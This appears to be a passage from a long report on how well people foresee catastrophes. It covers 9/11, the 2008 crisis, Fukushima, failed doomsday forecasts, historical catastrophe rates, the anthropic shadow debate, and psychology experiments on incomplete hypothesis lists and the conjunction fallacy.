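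The 9/11 Commission put imagination first in its list of four failures, ahead of policy, capabilities and management. But it also wrote that the possibility of an attack with hijacked aircraft was "imaginable, and imagined", and its more specific criticism was that nobody followed the idea up. After Pearl Harbor, American intelligence had developed a method for guarding against surprise attacks. Analysts would think how an enemy might attack, list the signs that would precede it, look for those signs, and prepare defences. Nobody applied this method to hijacked aircraft. One obvious sign would have been a suspected terrorist learning to fly large jets. In August 2001 the heads of the CIA received a briefing on such a man, titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on the warnings they gave.

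Officials had also expected a smaller attack. A week before the attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people, Clarke asked the national security adviser to imagine the day after a strike that had killed "hundreds" of Americans.

### The financial crisis of 2008

In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had noticed the crisis coming. The British Academy replied the following July that many people had foreseen a crisis, though not its exact form, timing or ferocity, and blamed "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people". The Academy made this diagnosis after the event, so testing it requires documents from before the crisis.

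In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented a paper to central bankers at Jackson Hole in Wyoming. He argued that investment managers earn large bonuses in good years but do not pay them back in bad ones. This gives them a reason to take risks that bring in a little extra nearly every year and very rarely cause an enormous loss. Because their employers compare them with one another, they tend to take the same risks at the same time. If losses came and nobody knew which banks had them, banks might stop lending to each other. Rajan thought the chance of a catastrophic meltdown had risen, though it was still small. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, told the meeting he found the paper's premise largely misguided.

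The panic unfolded much as Rajan had feared. *The Panic of 2007* (Gorton, 2008) attributes it to a loss of information about where the losses on risky "subprime" mortgages were and how large they might be. Lenders had designed these mortgages on the assumption that house prices would rise, and banks had bundled them into securities held by investors around the world.

Several people had also warned about house prices. The economist Dean Baker called them a bubble in 2002, and in June 2005 *The Economist* described the worldwide rise in house prices as the biggest bubble in history. In stories.finance's *The 2007-08 Subprime Mortgage Meltdown, Personally*, a former colleague recalls that Tom Zimmerman of the bank UBS was warning about mortgages in 2005. This recollection is weak evidence, but in February 2007 Zimmerman also published a list of six mortgage bonds that he expected to default.

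The best evidence comes from Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose collapse in September 2008 turned the panic into a worldwide crisis. In 2005 its analysts worked out what would happen to subprime securities under five assumptions about house prices. A study quoted by Econlib (2013) shows that the analysts had little trouble estimating the losses if prices fell. Only their worst case, which they called "meltdown", threatened the securities with the top AAA rating, and they gave it a probability of 5%. They gave a milder pessimistic case 15% and the cases in which house prices kept rising the remaining 80%.

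Lehman's analysts, at least, had imagined the scenario and set out its consequences in a table. The 5% chance they gave it was probably too low, because analysts of the time relied on recent American house prices. Their worst case was also too mild. It had prices falling by 5% a year for three years, about 14% in total, but they actually fell by more than a quarter. Even a 5% chance should have worried anyone who owned the securities, because an AAA rating is supposed to mean almost no chance of loss. Investors in general took the risk no more seriously. Frankel recalls in Project Syndicate that the VIX, an index of how much turbulence investors expect in the stock market, was close to a record low before the crisis.

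The British Academy's diagnosis better describes the profession as a whole. Mortgage analysts knew how a fall in house prices would affect securities, and Rajan knew how losses could stop banks from lending, but few people had connected the two.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan and disabled nearly all of its emergency generators. Without power to cool them, three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people had to leave the surrounding area.

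A similar wave had struck the coast to the north in 869. A court chronicle from 901 describes the sea flooding the land and drowning about a thousand people. In 2001 the geologist Koji Minoura and his colleagues reported that this tsunami and two earlier ones had left layers of sand far inland on the plain around Sendai. They estimated that such waves came every 800 to 1,100 years, and warned that more than 1,100 years had passed since the last one.

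In 2002 a Japanese government panel said that a great tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off north-eastern Japan, with a 20% chance of one within thirty years. In 2008 engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which operated the Fukushima nuclear plant, modelled the earthquake behind a deadly tsunami of 1896 as if it had struck off Fukushima, and calculated a wave of 15.7 metres. They also modelled the earthquake of 869.

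| | Height above sea level |
|---|---|
| Wave in the original design, 1966 | 3.1 m |
| Design wave after a review in 2002 | 5.7 m |
| Design wave after an update in 2009 | 6.1 m |
| TEPCO's estimate for a repeat of 869 | about 9 m |
| Ground under reactors 1 to 4 | 10 m |
| Flooding around those reactors on 11 March 2011 | up to about 15 m |
| TEPCO's estimate of 2008 for a great earthquake nearby | 15.7 m |

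In 2006 TEPCO's staff and the regulator's had also discussed how a flood above ground level could cut off all electric power. But in July 2008 TEPCO's managers, who doubted the panel's assumption, put off building any defences and asked a society of engineers to study the method further. The company gave the regulator the figure of 15.7 metres on 7 March 2011, four days before the wave arrived.

In the managers' defence, the estimate came from one model, and many seismologists disagreed with the panel. The estimate was also partly right by luck, since the real earthquake was far larger than the one in the model and broke a different part of the fault. A Tokyo court acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence in 2019. One died in 2024, and Japan's supreme court upheld the acquittals of the other two in 2025. But TEPCO ignored the scenario it had found, when its managers could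 have moved some generators uphill even if they doubted that a 15.7-metre wave would come. At Onagawa, a nuclear plant closer to the earthquake, another company had considered old tsunamis and built on ground nearly 15 metres high, and its reactors shut down safely.

### What insurers put a price on

Insurers look for dangers professionally, and they lose money if they miss one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares how they did with cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. Trout judges them mostly by their loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims. Insurers usually aim for 40 to 60%, and a ratio above 90% suggests they charged too little or had very bad luck.

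Insurers did well with dangers they had listed, even when they had little data. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion, but the loss ratio for cyber insurance in the United States that year was only 32.4%. Life insurers, who include pandemics in their calculations, came through COVID-19 fairly well.

The same pandemic caught other insurers unprepared. Business interruption insurers had not allowed for long lockdowns, and some who believed their policies excluded pandemics lost in court. Cyber insurers had not considered that a disease might have office staff working from home on poorly protected computers. Terrorism is an even clearer example, because before September 2001 American insurers usually included it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks then cost them $32.5 billion, and the price O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid per dollar of cover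 rose more than 275-fold.

Trout concludes that insurers are competent with known unknowns and fail "ruinously" with unknown unknowns. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in showing that insurers can price unfamiliar risks, and his evidence on nuclear accidents is weaker than he makes it sound. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core once in 400 years of reactor operation. A government report had estimated once in 20,000, and a later review of accidents favoured the insurers. But premiums also include a margin for caution and profit, and by 1981 the insurers had seen the accident at Three Mile Island, which happened after the government report. Five cores melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in the world's first 14,500 or so years of reactor operation. That is one in 2,900 years, about a seventh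 of the insurers' rate and seven times the government's. Counting less severe core damage would bring the rate closer to the insurers' figure. Insurers also cap what they pay, so they have never had to price the worst nuclear or cyber disasters in full.

Calling terrorism an unknown unknown is also a stretch. British insurers had stopped covering it fully in the early 1990s, after IRA bombs in the City of London, and the FAA had written down the method that the hijackers used. American insurers had left it out of their calculations. Listing a danger seems to matter a great deal, because people who list it usually go on to estimate it, while those who don't in effect treat the risk as zero. But one group may leave a danger off its list even though another group knows about it.

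### The cases so far

The grades for this section's four events apply to the dates in the table.

| | War (early 1914) | September 11 (August 2001) | Financial crisis (end of 2005) | Fukushima (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of event | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mechanism | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Probability | No record | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Scale | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Date | No | Partly | Partly | No |

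A layperson in 1914 could have got the idea of a great war from novels and newspapers, and most officers were planning for one. In 2001 anyone could have come across the idea of suicide hijackings, but the FAA's specialists dismissed it and Gore's team overlooked it, so all three searchers get a "possibly". Anyone who read a newspaper in 2005 and had heard of 1929 could have imagined a crash, though an economist might have agreed with Summers and dismissed the idea. A layperson might or might not have connected tsunamis with reactors before Fukushima, while a specialist could have read about the sand deposited by earlier tsunamis.

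The next table covers all ten events. For the bomb and the ozone layer, it shows the grades at their earlier dates, before the discoveries that made the danger much easier to see.

| | Layperson, one hour | Specialist, one hour | Team, several months | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death (1340) | Probably | Probably | Probably | Unclear |
| Influenza (1917) | Possibly | Probably | Probably | Underrated |
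| HIV (1975) | Probably not | Probably not | Possibly | Missing |
| COVID-19 (2019) | Probably | Probably | Probably | Ignored |
| Atomic bomb (1938) | Possibly | Probably not | Possibly | Underrated |
| Ozone loss (1973) | Probably not | Probably not | Possibly | Missing |
| First World War (1914) | Probably | Probably | Probably | Underrated |
| September 11 (2001) | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Underrated |
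| Financial crisis (2005) | Probably | Possibly | Probably | Underrated |
| Fukushima (2010) | Possibly | Probably | Probably | Ignored |

If "probably not" counts as a miss and "possibly" as half a miss, the layperson would have missed 40% of the ten events, the specialist 40% and the team 20%. These figures fall to 20%, 30% and 0% if every "possibly" counts as a find, and rise to 60%, 50% and 40% if every one counts as a miss. Grading the bomb and the ozone layer at their later dates, with "possibly" again counted as half a miss, gives 25%, 25% and 10%.

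People failed to think of the scenario in only two of the ten cases. In five, they thought of it but gave it too little weight. This supports the reply from history in a way that its users seldom mention, because someone who says they found no plausible scenario may have thought of the right one and rejected it.

These percentages are too unreliable to treat as detection rates. Even if the ten events were a random sample, four misses in ten would be compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The sample is not random, since most of the events were included because people argue about them. Adding the Second World War, which all three searchers would probably have found, would lower every figure a little, and adding a few obscure industrial poisons might raise them. The grades are also opinions formed after the event, and hindsight tends to make a scenario look easier to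 find.

The imaginary searchers also have an advantage over real ones because the grader has told them roughly where to look. The layperson in the Fukushima case is already thinking about nuclear power stations, and the one in 2005 is already thinking about the economy. A real searcher who asks how the world might go badly wrong first has to find the right subject.

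## Predicted catastrophes that did not happen

Those ten catastrophes all happened, but the record also includes predictions that failed. The five below are famous examples, so they are no more representative than the famous disasters were.

### War, famine, scarcity and a computer fault

In a 1932 debate on disarmament, Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, predicted that European civilisation would be "wiped out" in the next war, chiefly by aircraft. Clement Attlee, who became prime minister in 1945, expected the same unless governments restrained air warfare. The war came seven years later, and bombers destroyed cities. But Palladium puts the death toll at about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as in the Thirty Years' War, which armies fought with pikes and muskets. It estimates that tanks, aircraft and other new weapons caused less than a tenth of the deaths.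 Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their prewar populations in about a decade.

Baldwin correctly predicted the kind of event and the mechanism but overestimated the scale. Restraint may have helped a little, since neither side in Europe dropped poison gas on the other's cities, but nobody prevented the war. His prediction failed mainly because cities and states could survive far more bombing than he thought.

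In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois gave an exact date for doomsday. They fitted a curve to estimates of the world's population over two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the divisor shrinks to zero and the predicted population becomes infinite. That date was 13 November 2026, a Friday, as *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) pointed out a month beforehand. The curve was fairly accurate for a while. It gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, but 27 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than eight billion.

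An infinite population is impossible, so the date was partly a joke. The serious claim was that population growth would keep speeding up unless people controlled it. Growth slowed from the late 1960s because women were having fewer children. Family planning programmes contributed to this, but most couples were not limiting their families to prevent a catastrophe.

*The Population Bomb* (1968), a bestseller by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, begins by declaring that the battle to feed humanity is over. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate". Famines killed a few million people that decade, and the world's death rate fell. Plant breeders had been working on high-yield wheat since the 1940s, and India harvested a record crop the year the book came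 out.

Ehrlich's prediction was wrong even if his warning helped to prevent the famines, as his defenders sometimes say, because he had said that prevention was impossible. His warning also did harm. After his death, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that called him a visionary. Demsas (2026) objected in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that his vision had included pressing India to sterilise men with several children, with American helicopters to help.

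*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues, used a computer model to argue that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years by exhausting resources or accumulating pollution. This prediction is harder to judge because, read strictly, its deadline is 2072. But many readers expected shortages within decades, and Palladium notes that food, metals and fossil fuels are all more abundant now than they were then. Pollution was a real problem that people partly solved. In the 1970s most wealthy countries required factories to install filters and treat their waste, which was expensive but affordable.

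The year-2000 computer fault is the best example of a warning that people acted on. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. In 1998 the economist Edward Yardeni put the chance that this would cause a worldwide recession at 70%. Programmers had already been repairing software for years, a United Nations centre tracked each country's progress, and Russia and the United States cooperated to keep a glitch in their early-warning systems from starting a nuclear war. The predicted recession did not happen. Some of the hundreds of billions of dollars spent was probably unnecessary, because countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few failures, although those countries may have benefited from software that others had repaired.

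| Prediction | Confidence | What happened | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| War ends European civilisation (Baldwin, 1932) | Certain, once war came | About 7% of Europeans died | He overestimated the damage |
| Infinite population in 2026 (von Foerster and colleagues, 1960) | Exact date, if the trend held | About 8.3 billion people | Birth rates fell |
| Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s (Ehrlich, 1968) | Certain | A few million starved | Harvests grew faster than he allowed for |
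| Growth meets its limits by 2072 (Meadows and colleagues, 1972) | Conditional on unchanged growth | No collapse so far | Resources proved larger, and governments cut pollution |
| Recession from a computer fault (Yardeni, 1998) | 70% | No recession | Programmers fixed most of the faults |

None of these people predicted that every human would die, so their false alarms are only indirect evidence about extinction, as are the disasters in the reply from history.

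### Did every new technology frighten people this much?

In 2025 a writer worried about AI searched for predictions that earlier technologies would end the world and found almost none, although the investor Sarah Guo has claimed that people once thought this about everything from trains to electricity. The writer also found no credible claim that civilian nuclear power would end the world. Victorian doctors feared that the speed and jolting of trains might drive passengers mad, and railway by-laws assigned "insane persons" to a separate carriage. New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after a lineman named John Feeks died among the wires in full view of the street. Both were fears of local harm, and the fear of the wires was reasonable.

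The exception was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, saying it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory, replied that its safety studies had ruled this out, and leading physicists agreed. Physicists had taken similar fears about an earlier American accelerator seriously enough to commission a technical report. According to *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, 2005), the report examined whether collisions could create a black hole, turn ordinary matter into "strange" matter, or set off a change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light.

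The survey could easily have missed something, because the writer expected this result and relied on web searches and a chatbot. But Ben Landau-Taylor, who wrote the Palladium essay and is much more sceptical about AI catastrophe, also finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse before the First World War. The nearest thing was the worry that Britain would run out of coal, which interested few people besides intellectuals.

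The survey mostly excluded weapons, but they provide the clearest case of a leading expert proposing a detailed route to extinction that probably would not have worked. In 1950 Szilard described a hydrogen bomb cased in cobalt, whose fallout would stay lethal for years and might kill everyone on Earth. Landau-Taylor argues that winds spread fallout far too unevenly to cover the globe. Nobody has built such a bomb, so the claim is untested.

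### Do false alarms discredit new warnings?

People who know this history often use it against the latest warning. Their argument is roughly this.

1. Since the First World War, educated people have repeatedly predicted that some technology would soon destroy civilisation.
2. Civilisation is still here.
3. The new warning is another prediction of the same kind.
4. Therefore it is probably wrong too.

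Alexander has complained about a cruder form of this argument, that AI will be harmless because rulers once feared coffee and coffee turned out to be harmless. One example shows only that some warnings are false, which everybody already knew. He admits that people on his own side also argue from one example when they cite Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy. To show that people should generally discount warnings, someone would have to count how often people worry about nothing and how often they ignore a real danger, and Alexander doubts that anyone has done this.

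*Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives the example of a doctor who repeats a warning. The doctor tells a patient that nobody knows whether 100 mg of an experimental drug is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor says the same at 250 mg and at 500 mg, and the patient is fine each time. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies. The doctor never made a false prediction, because it was reasonable to say each time that "this might be the dangerous dose".

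The more confident a failed forecaster was, the more trust they should lose. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that each new shipment of weapons to Ukraine carries a 2% risk of provoking a Russian nuclear strike, and a 50% chance that the shipments carry no risk. If the 2% theory is true, three shipments will pass without a strike 94% of the time (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98), so three quiet shipments lower its probability only from 50% to 48.5%. If the theory had instead put the risk at 90% per shipment, three quiet shipments would have had a probability of one in a thousand under that theory, and its probability would drop from 50% to about 0.1%. Ehrlich predicted famine with that sort of confidence, so readers were right to stop trusting him on the subject.

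A sceptic would dispute the comparison with the drug because it assumes that every technology becomes lethal to the whole species if people develop it far enough. Nobody knows that this is true, whereas every drug is poisonous in a large enough dose, so the patient was certain to reach a fatal one if the doses kept doubling. Alexander says that AI must eventually become powerful, which is a weaker claim than that it must eventually be able to kill everyone.

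Others reply that only warnings supported by experts should count. *Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post about how to answer talk of "doomsday prophets", includes Will Petillo's tally of four such warnings. He marks the Malthusian crisis as false, and the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war as real threats that people at least partly averted. He concludes that such warnings usually describe real threats to human existence. The tally is too generous, because neither ozone loss nor climate change clearly threatened to kill every human being, and nobody can say whether a nuclear war would have happened without the efforts to prevent one. Petillo also says he compiled the tally from memory.

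Landau-Taylor's version of the argument from false alarms is the strongest, because it survives most of these objections. He describes how predictions of apocalypse become popular. Thinkers notice something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Some of them then describe vividly, with careful caveats, how it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original reasoning. If this happens as readily with imaginary dangers as with real ones, alarm among many clever people is poor evidence of danger.

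A history of false alarms can make a warning nearly useless as evidence, but it does not push the chance of catastrophe below what it was before the warning. As an invented example, suppose a new technology has a 1% chance of being catastrophic, and prominent scientists would warn about 90% of catastrophic technologies. If they also warned about 10% of harmless ones, a warning would raise the chance to about 8%. If they warned about 60% of harmless ones, it would raise the chance only to about 1.5%. Past false alarms also have no bearing on the scientists' argument, which readers can check for themselves.

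### How often catastrophes have happened

Counting disasters avoids some of the problems with counting warnings. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters to work out how often large numbers of people have died. Eleven events since 1500 each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. In his data, events that kill ten times the share of humanity are about a tenth as frequent. Events that kill 10% should therefore occur at a rate of 0.2% a year, or about a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years.

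All the events above the 1% line were wars, famines or epidemics, and many had several causes. Steinhardt found fewer large catastrophes since about 1950, when food supplies improved and the great powers stopped fighting one another directly. Records are worse for earlier centuries, so the true rate before 1900 may be higher than his lists show. He points out that none of the many technologies that appeared over these centuries has directly caused a catastrophe of this size.

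Extending the rule to an event that kills everyone would give a chance of 0.02% a year, or about 2% a century. Like the extended curve for epidemics, this figure deserves very little trust, because no event in the data comes close to killing everyone.

To estimate the risk of extinction itself, Steinhardt uses another reference class, the extinction of other species. The fossil record suggests that a typical species has about a one in a million chance of dying out in any given year, or 0.01% per century. But extinctions come in bursts. About 34% of mammal species disappeared between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, or roughly 0.1% per century, while the usual rate would have removed about 4% over the whole period. He follows researchers who think humans caused most of these losses outside Eurasia, with a changing climate contributing. Predators rarely wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve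 defences or become too scarce to support the predator. Humans were unusual because they reached new places faster than animals could adapt, and could eat other things when one species ran low.

Humans live nearly everywhere and can plan, so the ordinary rate for mammals probably overstates their risk from nature. The burst shows that the rate can rise tenfold or more when something new and capable appears, but people disagree about whether a new technology belongs in that category. Steinhardt thought AI belonged there, and added ten percentage points to his 5% estimate of the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. He chose the ten points by his own judgment, not from the counts.

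### The anthropic shadow

No list of past catastrophes could include one that killed everybody, because nobody would have survived to compile it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes people systematically underestimate how likely such events are. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could observe because nobody survived in them. Ćirković had earlier used the impact that ended the dinosaurs as an example in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Only an impact within a narrow range of sizes would have led to humans, so humans were bound to find one of about that size in their past.

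Tegmark and Bostrom used the same idea to argue that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not show that planet-sterilising disasters are rare. Even if such disasters struck a typical region of space every thousand years, any observers would still be somewhere that had been lucky. If they are right, the failure of every past doomsday prediction is hardly reassuring.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this is a mistake. He uses an example from Ćirković and his co-authors, in which a planet has a 50% chance of a giant eruption in each period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 have no eruption in the first period, and life survives on 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 planets that still have life, 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true rate is one in two, so the record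 on those planets understates it by a factor of 5.5.

That calculation is correct, but it starts from a known rate of eruptions and asks what survivors will see. People on Earth have the opposite problem: they know what they see and want the rate. Take a million planets like those above and a million quiet ones, where the chance of an eruption really is one in eleven, and follow them for eleven periods. (The rates are from the example, and the rest of the arithmetic is a simple extension of it.)

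| | Violent planets (1 in 2) | Quiet planets (1 in 11) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Still alive after eleven periods | 1,390 | 391,000 |
| Alive, with exactly one eruption on record | 540 | 38,600 |

Among planets where life survives, 39% of violent ones have a record of exactly one eruption, compared with 10% of quiet ones. Defenders of the anthropic shadow noticed this effect, but life survives on hardly any violent planets. Someone on a planet with one recorded eruption is therefore about 72 times as likely to be on a quiet planet as on a violent one, so one in eleven is a good estimate after all. Thomas says the defenders neglected the base rate because they considered what the record shows given that life survived, but forgot that survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare.

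He also imagines a Martian, Jill, who watches the Earth from Mars, where there is no such danger. Jill would have lived to see humanity's extinction, so the shadow does not affect her evidence, and she can reasonably treat the Earth's long survival as a sign that it is fairly safe. Jack, on Earth, knows everything Jill knows about its history. Thomas sees no reason why their estimates should differ merely because only Jill could have observed a different outcome.

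Toby Crisford had made a similar case in *Against Anthropic Shadow*. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* uses the shadow to answer the argument from false alarms, and a commenter there objects on the same grounds. Most people who discussed Rose's post on the paper, also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), were persuaded. Lukas Finnveden found a two-planet case in which one theory of how to reason about one's own existence gives a slightly higher risk than ordinary probability does, 38.5% instead of 35.7%. He and another commenter came to agree that this did not vindicate the original argument. Thomas grants that his own analysis relies on a disputed principle about when to trust known odds. Thomas's argument is probably stronger, since the defenders' case depends on leaving out the evidence in the middle row of the table.

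Even if Thomas is right, survival is reassuring only about dangers that have been present for a long time. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, which is strong evidence against a high natural risk of extinction. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If they had carried a 1% risk of extinction every year, humanity would still have had a 44% chance of reaching 2026. For a technology that is only a few years old, survival so far is almost no evidence of safety, whether or not there is an anthropic shadow.

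### From false alarms to a false-find rate

The share of warnings that prove false can differ greatly from the false-find rate, *f*. Suppose there are 100 harmless technologies and two dangerous ones, and experts find a plausible route to catastrophe for ten of the harmless ones and both of the dangerous ones. Ten of the 12 warnings (83%) are false, but *f* is only 10%, because the experts correctly found no such route for the other 90 harmless technologies. Histories of doomsday describe the ten false warnings but omit those 90 technologies. Trains and electric light belong among the 90, at least for extinction, which suggests that people do not find a way for just any invention to kill everyone.

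The failed predictions prove that *f* is above zero, even for forecasters with credentials. They also suggest that *f* is highest when the outcome depends on how people respond. Physicists could check the fear of black holes by calculation, and they did so before switching the collider on. Nobody could calculate in 1968 how Indian farmers would respond to new seeds, or in 1932 how Londoners would respond to bombs. Baldwin, von Foerster, Ehrlich and Yardeni all described a real pressure but underestimated what people would do about it. A scenario in which the victims have years to notice and respond therefore deserves more suspicion than one in which they do not. We cannot tell from the record whether *f* for a careful search into extinction is nearer 5% or 50%.

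## How complete a quick search for scenarios is

The grades for past catastrophes depend on guesses about what an imaginary searcher would have thought of. Psychologists have watched real people search, mostly on small problems, such as why a car won't start, where the experimenter has a fuller list of answers than any participant. These problems have little in common with human extinction, but the experiments measure how much people leave out of a list and whether they notice, which we can't measure from the historical record.

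### The car that would not start

Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge a list with pieces missing. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) summarises the study. Students looked at a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and divided 100 failures among those reasons. The full diagram had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students saw a pruned diagram, without three of the six. All the students read in the instructions that the named causes probably did not cover every possibility.

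A student whose diagram had no ignition branch should have counted ignition faults under "all other problems", so that category should have grown by the amount that people with the full diagram gave to the missing branches. Garage mechanics with about 15 years' experience also did the experiment.

| Cause | Students, full | Students, pruned | Mechanics, full | Mechanics, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
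| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 48.3% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% | 22.9% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39.0% | not shown | 38.1% | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 21.5% |

"All other problems" should have risen to 46.8% among the students and 44.1% among the mechanics. The students moved only about a sixth of the missing share to that category, and the mechanics about two fifths. Most of the rest went to the causes still listed. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as laypeople, which seems a little harsh given these figures, though only 29 mechanics took part.

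The more worrying result for anyone judging a risk came from a second study, in which people who saw a pruned diagram, with fewer causes listed, also thought the car was less likely to fail in the first place.

The experiment compares the groups' estimates only with each other, because nobody checked why cars really fail to start. The participants may also have reasonably assumed that the diagram included the main causes, as such diagrams normally do. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation by varying how believable the diagram's cover story was, and found that it accounted for none of the error. The main cause was that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and few come to mind for "all other problems". Ambiguous categories added to the error, because some of the missing causes could be counted under the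 remaining branches. A corroded cable, for instance, might count as a battery fault or a starting fault.

Russo and Laurette Dubé-Rioux had already found the error among hospitality managers in a 1988 study. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports that people who knew more about the subject made a smaller error but still did not correct fully for what was missing. In another of its experiments, people who had to come up with more reasons for a failure gave a *lower* share to "all other problems" than people who had to come up with fewer. The longer task felt harder, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few other causes existed. The people who relied on this feeling were those with little knowledge of the subject. A layperson who struggles for ten minutes to think of a route to extinction may likewise infer that few exist.

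### How long people's own lists are

The students and mechanics had a diagram to start from, but someone searching for possible catastrophes starts with nothing. According to *Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2017), people reason close to the ideal when given the possible explanations, but make systematic errors when they have to think of the explanations themselves.

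Charles Gettys and his team at the University of Oklahoma spent six years studying how people generate hypotheses. In Mehle's *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*, mechanics from the university's motor pool and undergraduates read descriptions of faulty cars and thought aloud about what might be wrong. *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980) reports that the mechanics averaged 3.36 possible causes per problem and the undergraduates 3.43. When the researchers pooled everyone's answers and removed the illogical ones, they had 17.8 causes per problem, so a typical person had found about 19% of them.

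Both groups were also far too confident. Each participant estimated the chance that the true cause was on their list. If all these estimates had been right, the pooled causes would have had a total probability of 504%.

A count of this kind gives a far-fetched cause the same weight as an obvious one, so the team devised a task that weighted answers by their probability. Participants learned which courses a student had taken and listed the subjects in which that student might be majoring. The team calculated the true probability of each major from the university's 166,858 enrolment records. On average, one person's list had a 33.5% chance of including the student's actual major. In a similar experiment, the average was 47.7% for students and 50.6% for professional course advisers. A complete list of every major with at least a 2% chance would have scored 88.9% in that experiment.

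These percentages are the closest laboratory equivalent to a detection rate. They could overstate how well people would find an unprecedented danger, because the participants knew that the answer was an ordinary university subject and had come across most of the subjects before. They could also understate it, because the car and student problems each had one right answer, whereas a search for catastrophes only has to find one plausible scenario. In an early experiment by Gettys and colleagues, only 20% of people thought of all three leading explanations for a set of facts, but 92% thought of at least one. So if there are several real paths to catastrophe, a search can succeed even if it misses most of them.

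The team later asked people for solutions instead of explanations, for example to a shortage of parking. Gettys (1983), in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, reports that a typical participant found two or three good ideas when there were 20 to 40 worth considering, and believed that only 2.5 to 5 remained. Paying people for good performance made no appreciable difference. *Decision making under uncertain categorization* gives a milder summary of the team's research, in which students found about half of the useful actions. How complete a search is probably depends on whether one counts individual ideas or broad kinds of idea. In one parking experiment, people missed most of the individual ideas, but in their first session they found about four of the six broad kinds, such as building more car parks or reducing the number of drivers.

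### When detail makes a scenario seem likelier

A searcher can also overestimate the probability of the scenarios they find. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because it can only happen if the first does. But the average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

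This error is the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is Linda, a fictional woman who was deeply concerned with social justice as a student. In one of their tests, 85% of people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Similarly, about 75% of people thought a letter home describing snowy mountains, clean streets and porches decked with flowers was more likely to come from Switzerland than from Europe, according to *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018). They seem to have judged how well the description fitted each place, and it fits Switzerland better.

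Because each forecaster saw only one version of the question, their answers are not open to the objection critics raise against the Linda problem, that people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. The two groups' estimates were inconsistent, so at least one was wrong, but not necessarily the higher one. The mention of Poland may have reminded some forecasters of a real danger that the others had forgotten.

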